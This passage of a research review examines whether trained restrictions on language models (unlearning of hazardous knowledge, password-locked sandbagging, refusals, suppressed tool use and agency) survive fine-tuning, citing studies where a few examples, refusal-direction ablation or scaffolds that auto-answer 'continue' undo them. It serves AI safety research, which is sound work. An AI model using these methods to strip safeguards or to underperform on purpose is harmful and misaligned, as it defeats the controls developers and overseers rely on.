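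Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reached a similar conclusion about RMU and another method, LLMU. Training on unrelated data almost completely restored the models' performance from before unlearning. In some cases, rephrasing a question or putting five worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy more than tenfold without any training.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of defences in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using 1,600 passages of hazardous biology. The original model scored 70% on WMDP's biology questions, and the unlearned versions scored between 24% and 32%. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned versions, using at most 16 optimiser steps and 128 examples. Their best attack raised the score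 to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. A single step on a batch of 64 examples added more than 25 points for six of them.

Some of the training passages in these attacks came from the hazardous material itself, so the design does not rule out as firmly as Deeb and Roger's does that the model learned the material during the attack. But the model is very unlikely to have learned biology from one training step on 64 passages.

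The eighth method, TAR, is designed specifically to resist fine-tuning, and its score rose only to 36%. But TAR had also badly damaged the model, lowering its conversation rating from 7.8 out of ten to 1.2, so Che and colleagues regard its resistance as unremarkable. Fine-tuning and other changes to the models' internals also overcame refusals in every safety-trained model they tested.

Developers who test a restriction only by trying prompts will tend to overrate it. For 64 of the 65 unlearned models and training snapshots in the study, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning extracted at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned eleven models on hazardous biology for 500 steps and tested them every 100. Performance did not change steadily, and some models recovered for a while before getting worse again, so two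 teams that stop at different points can reach different verdicts on the same model. Part of this may be noise, since each test had only 100 questions. They saw no relation between a model's size and its resistance, but the largest model had just 8 billion weights.

### Skills locked behind a password

A limit on agency would more often restrict a skill than a set of facts. The closest experiments use password-locked models, which *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) introduced. These models are trained to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it does not. Their good performance with the password shows that they still have the skill. Someone without the password sees only a mediocre model, much as the user of a deliberately limited agent would, and has to recover the skill by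 fine-tuning.

The team locked models with about 7 billion weights on writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, repeated many times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice test took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information about how to behave than a page of working code does.

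Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when the researchers had given each area its own password. A developer who locks several related skills separately therefore can't assume that someone with the weights will have to unlock each one separately.

There were failures too, and they are more informative about agency than the successes:

- Poor demonstrations set a ceiling. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model did better than its teacher but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many examples it saw.
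- Training on a subject that the researchers had not locked did little to unlock the ones they had.
- Reinforcement learning needed some early success. With only a right-or-wrong score and no demonstrations, it recovered most of the skill at coding and at explaining errors. In mathematics it did badly, because the locked model was imitating one so weak that it hardly ever reached a correct answer for training to reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning got nowhere.

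In a toy experiment with models of 18 million weights, those trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards by fine-tuning, though both amounts were small.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main result on a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. It built on the password-locked models and on *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), which also evaluates ways of drawing out hidden abilities. The researchers "locked" some versions of the model by training them to underperform on particular tests. Training on one correct demonstration of the locked test restored full performance in every locked model. Demonstrations from tests that were not locked did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse.

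Ten passages on other subjects were often enough to undo unlearning, but oddly, a holder who wants to undo a password lock apparently needs at least one example of the locked task itself. For most tasks, that example would be very easy to provide, since the holder presumably knows what the model is meant to do. It would be harder if the developer kept secret which skills it had limited, or if nobody else could perform the task well enough to demonstrate it.

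Greenblatt and colleagues did not specifically try to make their password lock hard to remove, and Taylor and colleagues caution that such locks may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises in other ways. Some researchers have since tried sturdier designs. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a lock made by training the model so that its internal activity, as well as its answers, differs when the password is missing. Its designers assume this makes the lock harder to break. The paper also reports that changing how the model begins its answer partly recovers the hidden ability without any training.

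### From short answers to long tasks

A trained limit on an agent's disposition looks very much like a refusal. A model that declines to work alone, or stops to ask permission, is making a choice it could make differently, and there is no obvious reason why that choice should be harder to retrain than a refusal to write malware. The limit may well be easier to get round. If fine-tuning removes most of the habit but the model still stops once every fifty steps, the holder can write a scaffold that answers "yes, continue" each time, and the pauses will hardly slow the work. A refusal to give dangerous information can't be bypassed as easily, because the text the user wants is missing.

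Limits on skill are less predictable. A WMDP question needs one correct letter, whereas an agent may have to get dozens of steps right in a row. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 60% of such tasks (0.99^50). If fine-tuning brings a restricted copy back to 97% per step, the copy will finish only about 22%. It then has 98% of the original's per-step accuracy but completes little more than a third as many tasks, far below the 90% that the earlier worked example required. Recovery rates from multiple-choice tests could therefore make agency look much easier to restore than it is, although the drop is less steep for real agents because they notice and repair some of their errors.

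Reinforcement learning could run into the same difficulty as it did with locked mathematics. Greenblatt and colleagues ran up to 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in all. If a restricted agent finished one long task in 10,000, that many attempts would produce about three successes to learn from, and each attempt would take far more computation than writing a short piece of code. But a holder can begin with tasks of two or three steps, where the model will sometimes succeed by luck, and lengthen them as the model improves. The holder can also train the model on demonstrations first. Open-weight models that are already good agents can supply these for most kinds of work, although the theorem-proving model shows that in a specialised field, no model may be able to produce a complete example.

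The finding about long answers favours whoever holds the weights. If one page of code can unlock a coding skill, a record of an agent's work on a single task, with dozens of decisions and tool calls, might teach as much as a great many ordinary examples. There is only weak evidence that tool use will be easier to remove than biology. A model learns much of its agentic skill late, in post-training, and two of Deeb and Roger's three methods seemed to erase only the birthdays, which they had taught by fine-tuning. But a birthday is an isolated fact, while using tools draws on reading, planning and coding, all of which the developer will want to keep.

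Repeating Deeb and Roger's test would not settle the matter, because it requires unrelated items, and Deeb and Roger say it does not suit a skill such as coding. Practice at booking flights may well improve a model's handling of spreadsheets, even if the model never had that skill before. To tell whether training recovers an old skill or teaches a new one, researchers would need to give the same training to a similar model that never learned to use tools. If the restricted model needed 100 examples to reach a given level and the untaught one needed 10,000, most of the skill must have survived. If both needed about the same number, the restriction had removed it.

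A holder will not care which of these happened, as long as little fine-tuning is needed. The useful experiment here would limit a working agent, fine-tune it, and count the long tasks it can finish afterwards. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* did part of this by training an open-weight model in an agentic coding environment, but the aim was to push the model's abilities as high as possible, not to restore one that a developer had removed.

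## Does agency come back as easily, and can it be added where it was never trained?

Lost agency can be restored about as easily as refusals can be removed. The clearest case is the theorem-proving model, which regained most of its skill at using tools after training on 100 worked examples. The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning can add agency that a model never had. For a few thousand dollars, researchers turned a mediocre coding agent into a much better one, yet OpenAI gained almost nothing from training a stronger model on hacking challenges. These experiments measured agency directly, unlike those on refusals and hazardous knowledge, but none limited a model's agency on purpose and then tried to undo the limit.

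### A theorem prover that stopped calling tools

Goedel-Prover-V2 writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open-weight model with 32 billion weights, on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. The resulting model was very good at proofs but almost useless with tools, even when the prompt told it to use them.

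Chung and colleagues measured the loss with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each question contains a request and descriptions of functions, such as ones for checking the weather or querying a database, and the model has to write the correct call. Some questions include only irrelevant functions, and the model should then call none of them. The team then fine-tuned the prover on 100, 1,000 or 18,000 records of tool use and tested it again.

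| Model | Correct calls, main set | Correct calls, "live" set | Correctly makes no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (the base model) | 89.4% | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 4.6% | 6.1% | 95.8% |
| After 100 records | 83.8% | 72.9% | 21.7% |
| After 1,000 records | 83.5% | 72.9% | 36.3% |
| After 18,000 records | 80.2% | 70.3% | 49.2% |

The hundred records all came from mathematics and involved a single tool, a search engine for theorems. They included nothing like a weather service or a file system, yet training on them restored 94% of the base model's score on the main set and 89% on the live set. At the batch size the team reports, 128 passes through the records took only about 50 optimiser steps. A version of the prover that had also been trained with reinforcement learning on Lean problems recovered just as well, from 18.1% to 85.8% on the main set.

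The prover lost little of its mathematical ability. Given 32 tries at each problem, it solved 25.8% of the 186 problems in ProofNet, up from 21.5%. Its score on another set, miniF2F, fell from 84.0% to 82.0%. These results matter because the restoration cost counts a restoration only if the model keeps its other abilities, though two sets of mathematics problems are a narrow check.

On ProofNet, the restored model also made useful searches with its tool, rather than merely producing text that looked like tool calls. More than 99% of its attempts included a working search, and 45 of the 48 problems it solved relied on a theorem that the search had returned. Nearly half of the retrieved theorems in its proofs never appeared in any of the original prover's attempts without search.

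### Was the skill still in the weights?

Chung and colleagues conclude that specialisation suppressed the prover's tool use but did not destroy it. They give three reasons of varying strength.

First, more data hardly helped. A model learning a new skill normally improves with more examples, but this one did as well with 100 as with 18,000. The team kept the total amount of training roughly equal across runs, so the comparison is about the variety of examples rather than the length of training. A simple test could produce the same pattern, since any capable model might quickly learn to write one correct call.

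They also point out that the skill carried over to unfamiliar tools and an unfamiliar format. The paper describes the training calls as XML and the test calls as JSON, two common data formats. But the sample record it prints has a JSON object inside XML tags, so the formats overlap more than that description suggests. The change in subject matter is better evidence that the skill carried over, because a hundred theorem searches contain very little information about how to fill in a database query. The model presumably already had most of what it needed.

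The last reason comes from blending the weights of the prover with those of Qwen3-32B, in steps of 10%. As the base model's share grew, tool use returned and the proofs got worse. The blended models mentioned tools well before they could call them, and the team takes this as a sign that some awareness of tools had survived the specialisation. But every blend included some of Qwen3-32B, which uses tools well, so the awareness may have come from that model.

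A comparison with a model that never learned to use tools would show whether the hundred records restored an existing skill or created a new one, but that comparison is missing. Suppression is still the more likely explanation, mainly because the skill spread so far beyond the training material.

It is less clear how far the result applies to a deliberate restriction. The prover lost tool use as a side effect of heavy training on something else. A developer who wanted to remove the skill would train against it directly and check many formats, which might remove more of it. But the prover was trained on 1.8 million examples, far more than in some unlearning experiments, which used fewer than 2,000 passages. A deliberate restriction could therefore be harder or easier to undo than this accidental one.

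None of the tests combined an unfamiliar setting with a long task, and an autonomous agent has to manage both. The questions about unfamiliar tools covered only a single turn, in which the model writes its calls and stops. The proofs required several rounds of searching and reading, but only with the tool the model had practised on.

The tool-using part of each training example came from Qwen3-32B, the model the prover's developers had started from. Someone holding a restricted model may not have its unrestricted parent, and would then need another model as a teacher. Plenty of open-weight models can write tool calls, so this is a small obstacle for ordinary work. It is a larger one if the restricted model's hidden skill exceeds that of any available teacher, because locked models trained on weak demonstrations often stayed well below their own hidden level.

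The restored prover quickly regained the ability to act, but not the judgment to leave tools alone when it should. In cases where making no call was correct, it made none 21.7% of the time, against 80% for the base model. The unrestored prover scored 95.8%, but only because it hardly ever called anything. Every training record contained a tool call, and Chung and colleagues think this taught the model to use a tool whenever one was available. The score rose to 67.1% with 120,000 records. They suggest adding examples in which no tool is needed, but they did not try it. For a holder, a needless search wastes a little money, while a needless payment or deletion could ruin the whole task.

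### Tool skills that researchers removed on purpose

Two projects have trained models to use tools less, and neither went on to fine-tune the models to see whether the change would last.

Cheng and Amiri developed ToolDelete, a method for removing a model's skill with chosen tools while keeping its skill with the rest. In models with about 7 billion weights, it cut the score on the chosen tools from 75.7 to about 30. Cheng and Amiri left attempts to re-teach the tools, and other attacks, to future work, so the effort needed to restore the skill is unknown. There is good reason to expect it to be small, because a model that still handles other tools can read a description, fill in arguments and interpret a result. Whoever holds the weights can describe the forgotten tool in the prompt, as they would a new one, or train the model on a few examples. To limit agency as a whole, a developer would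 have to remove the general skill of using tools, which ToolDelete is designed to preserve.

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* trains a model not to look up certain answers with tools, without removing its ability to use them. The experiments scored models by how much of a forgotten answer's wording appeared in their replies. A model with 4 billion weights scored 57.7 before unlearning and 44.6 after it. Search tools raised its score to 68.6, higher than the original model's score without them. The paper's extra round of reinforcement learning lowered it to 47.5. The model still completed 87.5% of tasks with unrelated kinds of tools it had not seen in that training.

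The adversary considered here writes the prompts and chooses the tools but does not change the weights. The restriction held up moderately well against this adversary. Swapping the search tools for similar ones left the score essentially unchanged at 46.7. Adding an instruction to retrieve information before answering raised it to 59.6, which recovered more than half of what the extra training had suppressed, without any retraining. The extra training had taken 128 steps, or about two hours on a server with four consumer graphics cards. The paper reports no later fine-tuning, but there is no obvious reason why undoing the habit should take much longer than instilling it.

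The wider literature does not fill the gap. Xu and colleagues, whose survey runs to late August 2026, list the use of a designated tool among the things researchers try to make models unlearn. They conclude that tests on models do not yet establish that removal lasts through later updates. Fine-tuning by someone who holds the weights is one such update. Until someone runs the experiment, the best evidence on deliberate limits on agency is the accidental case and the record of refusals and unlearning. Both suggest that agency would probably be easy to restore.

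### Making a working agent better

Adding ability is a different task, but a small number of examples can make a large difference here too. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion weights, on 78 demonstrations of software development and research. The model's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks such as building a chat program or comparing language models on a dataset, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%.

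The training set was larger than its 78 tasks suggest. Sixty of the tasks came from working developers and researchers, and the team derived the other 18 from changes to popular public software projects. Four doctoral students worked through the tasks with GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and repeated each one until it succeeded. The average record of this work is 42,400 tokens long, so the whole set has about 3.3 million tokens, as much text as 33,000 answers of 100 tokens each. This supports the earlier suggestion that a model can learn as much from one long record of an agent's work as from a great many short examples.

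The choice of demonstrations mattered more than their number. For comparison, the team trained the same model on three existing datasets. One with 10,000 examples of coding agents raised the score only to 47.8%. One with 7,610 examples of web research lowered it to 36.7%, and one with 260 examples lowered it to 29.2%. A holder who collects whatever records are available could therefore make an agent worse.

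But GLM-4.5 was already an agent. Its developers had built it partly for agentic work, and Xiao and colleagues report that it called tools successfully 90.6% of the time. Their experiment shows how far a few demonstrations can improve an existing agent, but it cannot show that a few demonstrations would create one.

Even the improvement may be narrower than it looks. The average of seven scores from other tests of tool use and coding rose only from 42.1% to 45.6%. (The paper reports a bigger rise because its average includes AgencyBench.) Without tools, the average on the same tests barely moved, from 48.7% to about 50%. Some of the gain on AgencyBench probably came from practice on very similar work. The team recorded the demonstrations in the same scaffold it used for the test, and the paper's example of a user's request, building a game of Gomoku in stages, is also one of the ten test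 tasks.

The same demonstrations also helped a weaker model less. GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion weights, rose from 17.0% to 34.3%, still below the larger model's score before any of this training.

The best source on prices is work on coding agents. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes an inexpensive training recipe from Ai2, an American research institute. The team started from Qwen3-32B, as Goedel-Prover's developers did, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems where the repaired program must pass the project's own tests. The model solved 24.4% of them before fine-tuning and 49.5% after, about the same as Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight coding model of similar size. Reaching that level costs about $9,000, including the cost of producing the training examples. For $2,000, or 40 days of work by a single processor, the recipe beats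 earlier agents whose makers had published their data and methods as well as their weights.

Much of the saving comes from the way the team makes its examples. A teacher model receives a randomly chosen function from a public software project and a vague statement that something is wrong near it. It makes a change and writes a description of that change. Then it starts again with only the description and tries to reproduce what it did. The team scores the second attempt by

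r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|,

the share of the lines in the first change, P₁, that reappear in the second, P₂. If the first change has 20 lines and the second reproduces 10 of them, r is 0.5. No one has to write tests or set up an environment to run them.

Surprisingly, an attempt's score hardly affected its value for training. In comparisons with up to 7,400 examples, attempts that reproduced none of the original change trained the model as well as attempts that reproduced all of it. Shen and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt still shows how to interpret an instruction, find the relevant code and turn an intention into an edit. This saves anyone holding the weights a good deal of work, since checking examples is often the laborious part. They have also published their code and more than 200,000 records, so others can skip most of the work of producing data.

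Some training recipes work less well. After training on 4,776 demonstrations from an older method, Qwen3-32B solved 25.3% of the problems, hardly more than with no extra training. It solved 30.0% when trained on the same number of demonstrations from the new method, with the same teacher.

The starting model also matters. The team chose Qwen3-32B over an older model because it was better at calling tools, and they say a model that can't reliably produce valid calls cannot work as a coding agent. Removing tool calling may still give a developer little protection, because Goedel-Prover, a descendant of Qwen3-32B, had lost the skill almost completely and regained most of it from 100 records. A holder could restore tool calling first and then train the model on coding, which would account for most of the cost, though neither team tried the two in sequence.

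A student model rarely does much better than its teacher. The $9,000 model learned from GLM-4.6, which solves 60.8% of the problems. A version that learned from GLM-4.5-Air, which solves 50.5%, reached 46.6%. When the team trained a model on a single software project, for about $1,300, it matched its teacher on that project. Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its teacher's level, but it stalls if the model's own attempts nearly always fail. That may be why an earlier project that used reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion weights reached only 9.4%, while training on demonstrations brought the same model to 31.7%.

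### When more training adds little

In contrast to these successes, one large attempt mostly failed. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it investigated how dangerous a capable holder of the weights could make it. The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialised data and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers simulated this attacker using the company's own best training methods. The study does not report how much the company spent.

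For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a terminal equipped with security software and could browse the web. After training, it scored slightly higher on professional-level challenges that were new to it, but the difference was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, which require a longer sequence of steps, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers also tried training on a stronger model's successful attempts and having the model pick the best of several possible next actions. None of these additions improved results by more than four percentage points.

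OpenAI says the extra training helped so little partly because the released model had never refused any of the cybersecurity tests, so removing its refusals made no difference. Web access also helped little. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most of the failures came from weaknesses that would hold back an agent in any field. The model misjudged time limits, wrote tool calls that the software could not read, made poor use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. Its developers had already trained it extensively as an agent, and a few hundred more exercises did not fix these problems.

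Scores on many of the study's biology tests rose substantially, which suggests that the training methods were not the reason for the small gains in cybersecurity. On one test of free-form answers, the released model scored zero because it declined every question, while the altered model exceeded the human experts' baseline. The gains came mostly from removing refusals and from using a web browser. These results concern refusals and hazardous knowledge, but they help to explain why the same kind of training achieved very little in cybersecurity, where nothing had been holding the model back.

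One failure is limited evidence. The company acknowledges that its training sets were small and its scaffolds simple, and that more elaborate scaffolds have raised scores in other work. Its 264 challenges are few compared with the tens of thousands of records available for training coding agents. It also left out a third area of risk, AI systems that improve themselves, partly because it judged, without testing it, that fine-tuning was unlikely to improve the relevant agentic skills much.

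The study is also more than a year old, and open-weight models have improved greatly since then. GLM-5.3, for example, wrote some working browser exploits in Anthropic's tests. The gpt-oss scores therefore don't show what a current model could do after similar training. The lack of improvement might not carry over to a current model either, because a stronger model succeeds more often at hard tasks, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce.

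### Does one rule fit these results?

The experiments seem to suggest that a little fine-tuning can bring out abilities a model already has, but that fine-tuning extends those abilities only slowly.

| Study | Starting model | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Specialist that had lost its tool use | 100 records | 4.6% to 83.8% on single-turn tool calls |
| Xiao and colleagues | Capable general agent | 78 long records | 45.1% to 73.5% on ten long tasks |
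| Shen and colleagues | Good at tool calls, weak at coding tasks | Thousands of records, about $9,000 in all | 24.4% to 49.5% on software problems |
| OpenAI | Extensively trained agent | Reinforcement learning on 264 challenges | No clear change on hacking challenges |

The first and last rows fit the rule well. The prover inherited a skill from Qwen3-32B that specialisation had hidden, and 50 optimiser steps brought it back, whereas gpt-oss had no hidden skill at hacking and its scores hardly moved. The middle rows are harder to place, because GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-32B may have been capable of much better work all along or may have learned something new. If the only evidence that an ability was latent is that it appeared after little training, the rule is true by definition and can't be used to make predictions.

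To avoid this, researchers need a measure of latent ability they can take before training. One candidate is to let the model try each task many times and count the tasks it solves at least once. OpenAI did something like this, and estimated from the trend that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. By that measure most of the ability was present, so the rule predicts that fine-tuning would bring it out, but it did not. The rule fits this result better if "latent" means something that the model, or the one it came from, once did reliably, since an occasional lucky success is apparently not enough.

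Most deliberate restrictions would meet this stricter definition. If a developer trains a capable agent and then suppresses its agency, the finished model comes from one that acted reliably. This makes it like the theorem prover and unlike gpt-oss, which was hard to improve because it had already had so much agentic training. The failed gpt-oss experiment is therefore poor evidence that a trained limit on agency would last.

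Doubling a model's success on real software problems cost about $9,000. That process is slow only compared with reviving the prover, which took a hundred records. The price might deter a hobbyist, but it would not deter a company, a criminal group or a state.

Demonstrations can bring a restricted model up to roughly the level of the best teacher that a holder can use. If the unrestricted model would have been far better than any such teacher, the holder soon has an ordinary agent but may need reinforcement learning, which demands more of software and staff, to recover the rest. Restricting a leading model could therefore delay full recovery for longer than these experiments suggest, unless the missing ability returns along with ordinary agency, as the prover's skill with databases did.

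None of the four studies began with a model that had never learned to use tools, so whether agency can be added as easily as it is restored remains largely open. It certainly can be added, since developers do so in their own post-training. Xiao and colleagues mention an early example, Toolformer, which in 2023 showed that language models can learn to call outside software in a largely self-supervised way. What this would cost an outsider today is unknown. An inexpensive test would be to train a model fresh from pretraining on the prover's hundred records, and then on the coding records that Ai2 has published. If it became a good agent at a similar cost, withholding agentic training would protect a model little better than suppressing the skill afterwards.

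## Why do trained restrictions come off so easily?

Trained restrictions come off easily mainly because training tends to change when a model uses an ability but leaves most of the ability in the weights. Researchers have found this pattern in small models built for study, in refusals and in memorised facts. They disagree about where in the model the change occurs, and about whether the amount of original training data affects how quickly the change disappears. Only the theorem prover's recovery is direct evidence about agency, and the other results apply to agency by analogy.

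### A wrapper around an intact skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small models on tasks simple enough to analyze. One model learned to count particular letters in a string. They then fine-tuned it to report the number of b's in strings that had exactly one more b than a. The model could use its existing skill to count the a's and then add one, and the evidence suggests that it did. After gentle fine-tuning it no longer reported the number of a's, but deleting just 5 to 15 neurons brought that answer back. The researchers call such a small addition to an existing skill a wrapper.

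They also tried to remove a skill from models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them further to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same further training to a model that had never been trained on twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, for a suppression method that reduced twists to the comparison model's level.

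| Steps of further training | Twists suppressed | Twists never learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The suppressed model started ahead, but the untaught one caught up. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on about 16 stories, and small differences mean little. The training loss is stronger evidence. In the suppressed models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

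The head start was smaller in the least favourable version of the counting task, where the old skill took about 3,000 steps to revive and a model learning it afresh took 4,500. Larger weight updates during the first fine-tuning also changed the underlying skill more. Gentle fine-tuning therefore usually produces a wrapper, but harsher training can change the skill itself.

### A worked example with a gate

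Simple arithmetic shows why a wrapper is so much easier to undo than a real loss. Suppose a skill consists of the right answers to 1,000 separate situations, each of them +1 or −1. The model's output is

y = g·f(x),

where f(x) is the stored answer for situation x, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that acts on every situation. Restriction training takes g from 1 to 0 and leaves f alone, so every output becomes 0.

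A holder now fine-tunes on one example at a time, with the loss ½(y − f*(x))², where f*(x) is the right answer. Because the stored answers are still right, the slope of the loss with respect to g is g − 1. With a step size of 0.5, each update moves the gate halfway to 1:

0 → 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.875 → 0.9375.

After four updates, all 1,000 outputs are at 94% of full strength, although the training covered four situations at most.

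Suppose instead that the developer had erased f and left the gate open. Each update would then repair only the answer to the situation in its example. Bringing every answer to the same 94% would take four updates for each of 1,000 situations, or 4,000 in all.

Counting optimiser steps can hide this difference, because one large batch could include all 1,000 situations, and four such batches would restore even the erased skill. The holder would still need 1,000 different examples to restore the skill, but only one to reopen the gate. These numbers exaggerate the difference, because real situations overlap and practice on one helps with others.

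The restriction in this example would last longer if each situation had its own gate, because reopening them all would again take 4,000 updates. It would also last if training had set both g and f to zero. The slope for each is proportional to the other, so ordinary training would never move either. Rosati and colleagues describe the same contrast formally, using two versions of a tiny model that contain equally little information about the right answer, yet one recovers in a single step and the other never does. Someone who holds the weights could make the second version trainable by adding small random numbers to them, but would then have to teach the skill from the beginning.

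### Where the gate sits in a refusal

Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few words of its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the probabilities that chat models and their pretrained originals gave to each next token in the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. A pretrained Llama-2 model with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A developer can therefore get most of the visible effect of safety training by teaching the model to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

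Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun to comply. People who write example answers don't start to comply and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the scoring rule has few harmful continuations to penalise.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that the first few tokens of the model's answers changed most, which helps to explain how quickly refusals disappear. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two optimiser steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

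Safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppresses unsafe text throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. The paper uses this depth to explain why its models better withstood attacks that supply the opening words of an answer. Fine-tuning could still undo the restrictions in such a model, because it can change later words too.

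Refusals also depend on a narrow part of the model's internal activity. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is one pattern across that list. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found such a pattern by comparing average activity on two sets of prompts. The chat models tested normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Blocking the pattern effectively disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

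Later work supports the practical result but not the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found sets of up to five independent directions in every model they tested, and any mixture of them controlled refusal. According to a review of this research in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. Some attacks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

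In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals as well as requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, and the model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Blocking was more selective, since blocking the safety direction stopped most safety refusals but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests. Blocking a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals of every kind.

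These results fit well with the importance of an answer's first few words. Joad and colleagues measured activity at the token just before the answer, which they treat as the point where the model commits to a response. A decision made there would show up in those first words. Refusal thus seems to depend on several mechanisms, but few enough for one intervention to disable most of them.

### Hidden facts and lost ones

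An accidental loss of knowledge can be just as superficial. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 fictional people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

In a test like Deeb and Roger's, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Copies saved during the first 150 steps of training on the new people scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of that training still scored 96%. Most of the forgetting was therefore what they call "spurious", meaning that the model still had the facts but had stopped answering with them.

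After fine-tuning on ten examples removed Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals, fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals raised its safety score from zero to about 99%. The first round had apparently suppressed the model's ability to refuse rather than erased it.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can lose access to so many facts at once. In their simplified network, the internal representations of all facts share a component of strength α. When the network learns n new facts, the shared part of the corrections shifts every old fact with weight α, while the part specific to one new fact has a weight of only 1/n. With α = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the shared part has 500 times the weight. The old facts shift together and become unreadable long before training overwrites them individually.

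In a larger model trained on invented biographies, subtracting the common shift removed this sudden collapse. The model still lost individual facts more slowly, and that loss was real. The common shift was strong when the new answers all came from one part of the vocabulary, and it largely cancelled out when they came from all over it. Refusal training looks like the case with a strong shift, because it teaches similar answers to thousands of different requests. By this reasoning, a developer who wants to destroy a skill should avoid training the model towards one uniform response, even though such training is the quickest way to hide the skill.

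Researchers disagree about which layers are responsible. Jain and colleagues often located the wrapper in the second half of the model, whereas Zheng and colleagues stress the layers nearest the input. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes spurious forgetting to shallow alignment and argues that retraining only the output layers can reverse it. These studies used different models and tasks, so each may be right about its own case. A developer can't assume that protecting one set of layers will preserve the restriction.

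### Does a model spring back towards its pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a different explanation, based on quantities of data. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training does, and they argue that further fine-tuning moves a model back towards the larger dataset. They call this elasticity. Let |Dᵢ| be the size of dataset i, and let Δᵢ be how much a small disturbance worsens the model's fit to it. Their result is roughly

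|D₁|·Δ₁ ≈ |D₂|·Δ₂, so Δ₂/Δ₁ ≈ |D₁|/|D₂|.

If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and safety training used 10 billion, the same disturbance would damage the safety training about 1,000 times as much as the pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further.

The proof treats a language model as a program for compressing data. It assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, that the disturbance is small compared with the safety data, and that the model learns all the datasets together. Real fine-tuning happens after the other training and uses its own data, so the proof doesn't describe the usual attack very closely.

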